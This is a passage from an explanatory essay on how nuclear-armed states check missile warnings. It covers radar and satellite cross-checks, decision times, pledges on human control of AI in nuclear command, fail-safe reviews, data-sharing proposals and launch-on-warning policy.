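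Podvig thinks geography is the main obstacle to double-checking, because the radars detect missiles too late to usefully check the satellites. This seems right for missiles launched from submarines but too pessimistic for land-based ones. According to Washington Monthly, radar would detect a missile from Wyoming about 17 minutes before impact. Postol estimates that tracking the incoming missiles, sending a launch order, and getting their own missiles launched and clear of the silos would take the defenders five to nine minutes, leaving eight to 12 for a decision. A submarine attack would give seven to eight minutes of radar warning, leaving three minutes at best after the same steps.

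Gaps in the satellite network also make it harder to dismiss a radar alarm, because the satellites' silence then counts for less.

### Other nuclear-armed states

Britain shares the American system. One of the system's radars is at Fylingdales in England, and SI 534-16, the 2011 US instruction on missile warning, lists a British space operations centre among those that receive its reports. If a British officer asks NORAD to confirm a warning, both may therefore be relying on the same reading. Britain and France can also wait before responding, because each keeps missile submarines at sea that should survive a first strike. China has both satellites and radars, but no firm public evidence shows whether it requires both to agree.

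Much less reliable information is available about India and Pakistan. Neither is known to have satellites that watch for missile launches, and their closeness would make any check difficult. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curve, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path takes a time of

t = √(2R/g)

where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 700 kilometres or so between Islamabad and Delhi, that is a little over six minutes. By Marsh's figures, the American system would need 5.5 to 9.5 minutes just to get a radar detection. Radars near the border could detect a missile sooner, but the leaders would have hardly any time to confer.

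In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan, and publicly admitted it two days later. A second sensor would only have confirmed that the missile was real, so Pakistan's best protection was not having to respond before it landed.

Outsiders know even less about how North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, would check a warning. Both countries may have safeguards, but without public evidence, outsiders can't count on them.

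### Rules on AI and human control

Governments have said more about AI in nuclear command than about sensors. In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress included a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (quoted in Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). (Peter Hays of George Washington University is not Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute.) The safeguards it lists include human action in carrying out a president's order and the validation of messages from command authorities. This validation is a source check, but it applies to orders sent to the forces, not to warnings sent to the president.

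In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use.

President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had made a narrower commitment in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding and does not cover the information behind that decision.

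Britain, France and the United States had used broader wording in a 2022 paper for the United Nations. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. Almost the same words appeared in the draft of a US-led declaration on military AI, but the final version leaves out nuclear weapons altogether.

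The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, it demanded that humans control and oversee nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, no nuclear weapons state supported it.

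General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. A vote against one doesn't prove that a government wants to automate its nuclear forces, since Britain, France and the United States had all promised human control three years earlier. In the latest appeal, on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the use of AI (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

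### Why a human decision is not enough

A government could keep all these promises and still have a dangerous warning system. Suppose a computer merges the data from every sensor and displays a 97% chance of attack. An officer reads the number to the president, who has two minutes to decide and orders a launch. Humans inform the president, make the decision and carry it out, but nobody has to ask whether the radar detected anything, whether the data came from a test or how the computer arrived at 97%.

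Human judgment has some value, but even a very good judge adds much less than a second sensor. In the running example, a satellite alarm means a 1 in 1,900 chance of attack. If an officer accepts every real alarm and rejects nine out of ten false ones, an alarm that the officer accepts has a 1 in 190 chance of being real. Confirmation by an independent radar raises the chance to 96%. An officer who simply accepts the computer's number does not improve the odds at all.

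Shanahan warns that a real crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the information that leaders receive. The wording on "informing" the president's decision is better than a promise about the decision alone because it also applies to the officers who assess a warning. But it doesn't specify what they should check, and a rule aimed at false alarms would have to. For example, it could forbid a high-confidence report until separate infrared and radar results both showed an attack.

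### Fail-safe reviews

A government can also look for weaknesses before they cause an alarm. Isabelle Williams describes one way to do this, the fail-safe review, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026). Fail-safe reviews are independent, wide-ranging, periodic checks of how well a country guards against anyone using its nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. A commission led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick completed one for the United States in 1992, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

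Such a review has to cover ordinary equipment as well as weapons. Hayes quotes a general's account of the old Strategic Command headquarters in Nebraska, where burst water pipes caused major computer outages in December 2010 and January 2011. Ageing fans caught fire about once a month until 2010, and the building needed all three of its cooling units to keep its computers running. The command moved to a new centre in 2018, and less than a year later the Missouri River flooded much of the base. These faults didn't cause false alarms, but a failure of cooling or power can cut off several sources at once.

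Williams argues that reviews must now cover AI wherever it could influence a nuclear decision, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. The people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

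Her organisation campaigns for these reviews, but the case for including intelligence tools in them is strong. In 2026, a chatbot error in an intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. A review limited to launch systems would have missed the error because the report was outside nuclear command.

In a useful review, reviewers would trace several past warnings from the sensor to the president's briefing and ask at each step what a false reading could have changed. They could also disconnect one sensor during an exercise to see whether officers noticed the loss of their independent check. But governments can ignore a review's findings. NORAD knew that it needed a separate test computer before the false alarm of November 1979, but did not get the money until afterwards. If the findings stay secret, other countries also can't tell whether anyone has acted on them.

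### The joint centre that never opened

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin discussed sharing warning data in 1998. According to Washington Monthly, the United States and Russia tried it for about three weeks around New Year 2000, when people feared the date change would make computers fail. Eighteen Russian officers worked at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado to make sure nothing went wrong.

In June 2000, Clinton and Putin signed an agreement to open a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers were to work there side by side and exchange processed data from their satellites and radars almost immediately. For each ballistic missile, the data would have included the time and area of launch, the missile's general type and direction, and the expected time and place of impact.

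If Russian satellites had reported a missile from a third country, such as North Korea, Russian officers could have checked whether American satellites had detected a launch at the same time and place. Assuming the Americans detected and reported 95% of such launches, a reply that they had detected nothing would have cut the odds of a real launch twentyfold. A matching American report would have made it much less likely that the Russian report came from a satellite fault or a reflection visible from only one angle.

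The data would have been least useful for checking an alarm of an American attack, the kind Russians feared most. If Forden is right that the United States would not share signs of its own attack, American officers would report no launches whether the alarm was true or false, so their report could not help Russian officers tell which it was. The centre might still have helped indirectly, because years of comparing data on test launches would have shown officers on both sides where their own sensors were wrong.

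According to Washington Monthly, the centre failed because of the tensions that followed Putin's election in 2000. The two governments also failed to settle practical questions, such as taxes on American equipment and liability for accidents. The building intended for the centre was empty when President George W. Bush met Putin in 2001.

Postol proposes that the United States give Russia infrared sensors instead. Russian officers could then collect their own data rather than ask Americans for it, and Postol argues that owning the sensors would not teach Russia how to make them. But trust would still be a problem, because Russian engineers would have to satisfy themselves that the sensors had no hidden flaw.

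### Sharing procedures instead of data

In July 2026, Hayes made the more modest proposal that nuclear-armed states tell each other how their warning systems work. He believes the laws of war create a duty to do everything possible to avoid a nuclear war, and he calls this exchange a "necessary and minimum starting point" for meeting it.

His main reason is that governments lack a common vocabulary. Many terms in SI 534-16 are unique to US Strategic Command and unknown to its adversaries and, in important respects, even to its allies. American theatre warning units accept more false reports in exchange for speed. In a crisis, a foreign officer who intercepted one of their warnings without knowing this might take it for a considered American judgment that missiles were flying.

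Hayes also worries that today's more centralised warning system could spread and amplify a regional error within seconds or minutes. In the 1980s, some experts were reassured that regional American commands were only loosely connected, which could keep one command's mistake from reaching the others. Each country also adjusts its procedures to its adversaries' behaviour, so a misunderstanding in one country can affect another.

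Knowing the procedures might have helped Soviet officers interpret the American response to the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980. For example, they would have known that an airborne command post could take off as a routine precaution during a threat assessment conference. This knowledge would not have revealed any sooner that the alarms were false.

However, an attacker could use the same information. An enemy that knew how many missiles would trigger a conference could send fewer, and one that knew of gaps in radar coverage could fly through them. The United States released SI 534-16 in 2018, seven years after issuing it, and blacked out many passages.

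Some of this secrecy achieves little. Hayes notes that the released text conceals the location of a satellite relay station in Guam, although researchers have identified the site and watched its construction in satellite photographs. Governments could share general rules without revealing their weak points. The published text explains how the coverage ratings work, but not which areas have a green rating today. A state could similarly keep its alarm thresholds and current coverage secret but disclose that it requires two kinds of sensor, how it marks exercises and how it cancels a false report, though other states might not believe it.

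### More time to decide

Sharing procedures may help officers use their time better, but a government can give them more time only by ending its reliance on launch on warning. It could adopt a policy of waiting until nuclear explosions confirm an attack, or make its missiles slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads separately. In 2013, President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, but the United States kept the option.

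In Barrett and colleagues' model, about 40% of false alarms about submarine-launched missiles last longer than leaders have to decide. If leaders could wait even 30 minutes, that share would fall to about 1 in 5,000. The model is probably too optimistic about rare faults that take much longer to recognise. But after 30 minutes, most of the missiles in a real attack should have landed, so the absence of explosions would show that the alarm was false.

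The argument against waiting is that it could weaken deterrence. An enemy that knows the silo missiles will stay in place may believe it can destroy them on the ground. If it must assume they will be launched before its warheads arrive, it has less to gain from striking first. Making missiles slower to launch creates another danger in a crisis. If one country starts readying its missiles again, the other may think it is preparing to attack and rush to ready its own, or strike before the work is finished.

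Those who favour waiting reply that submarines at sea could still retaliate even if an enemy destroyed the silos. For a country with such submarines, this seems the stronger argument, because launch on warning protects only part of its forces and makes all of them more dangerous during a false alarm. Russia has less reason to accept it if its leaders doubt that their submarines would survive. AI could create the same doubt in other countries. Shanahan warns that if an adversary could use AI to find submerged submarines reliably, a government might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and have more reason to strike first.
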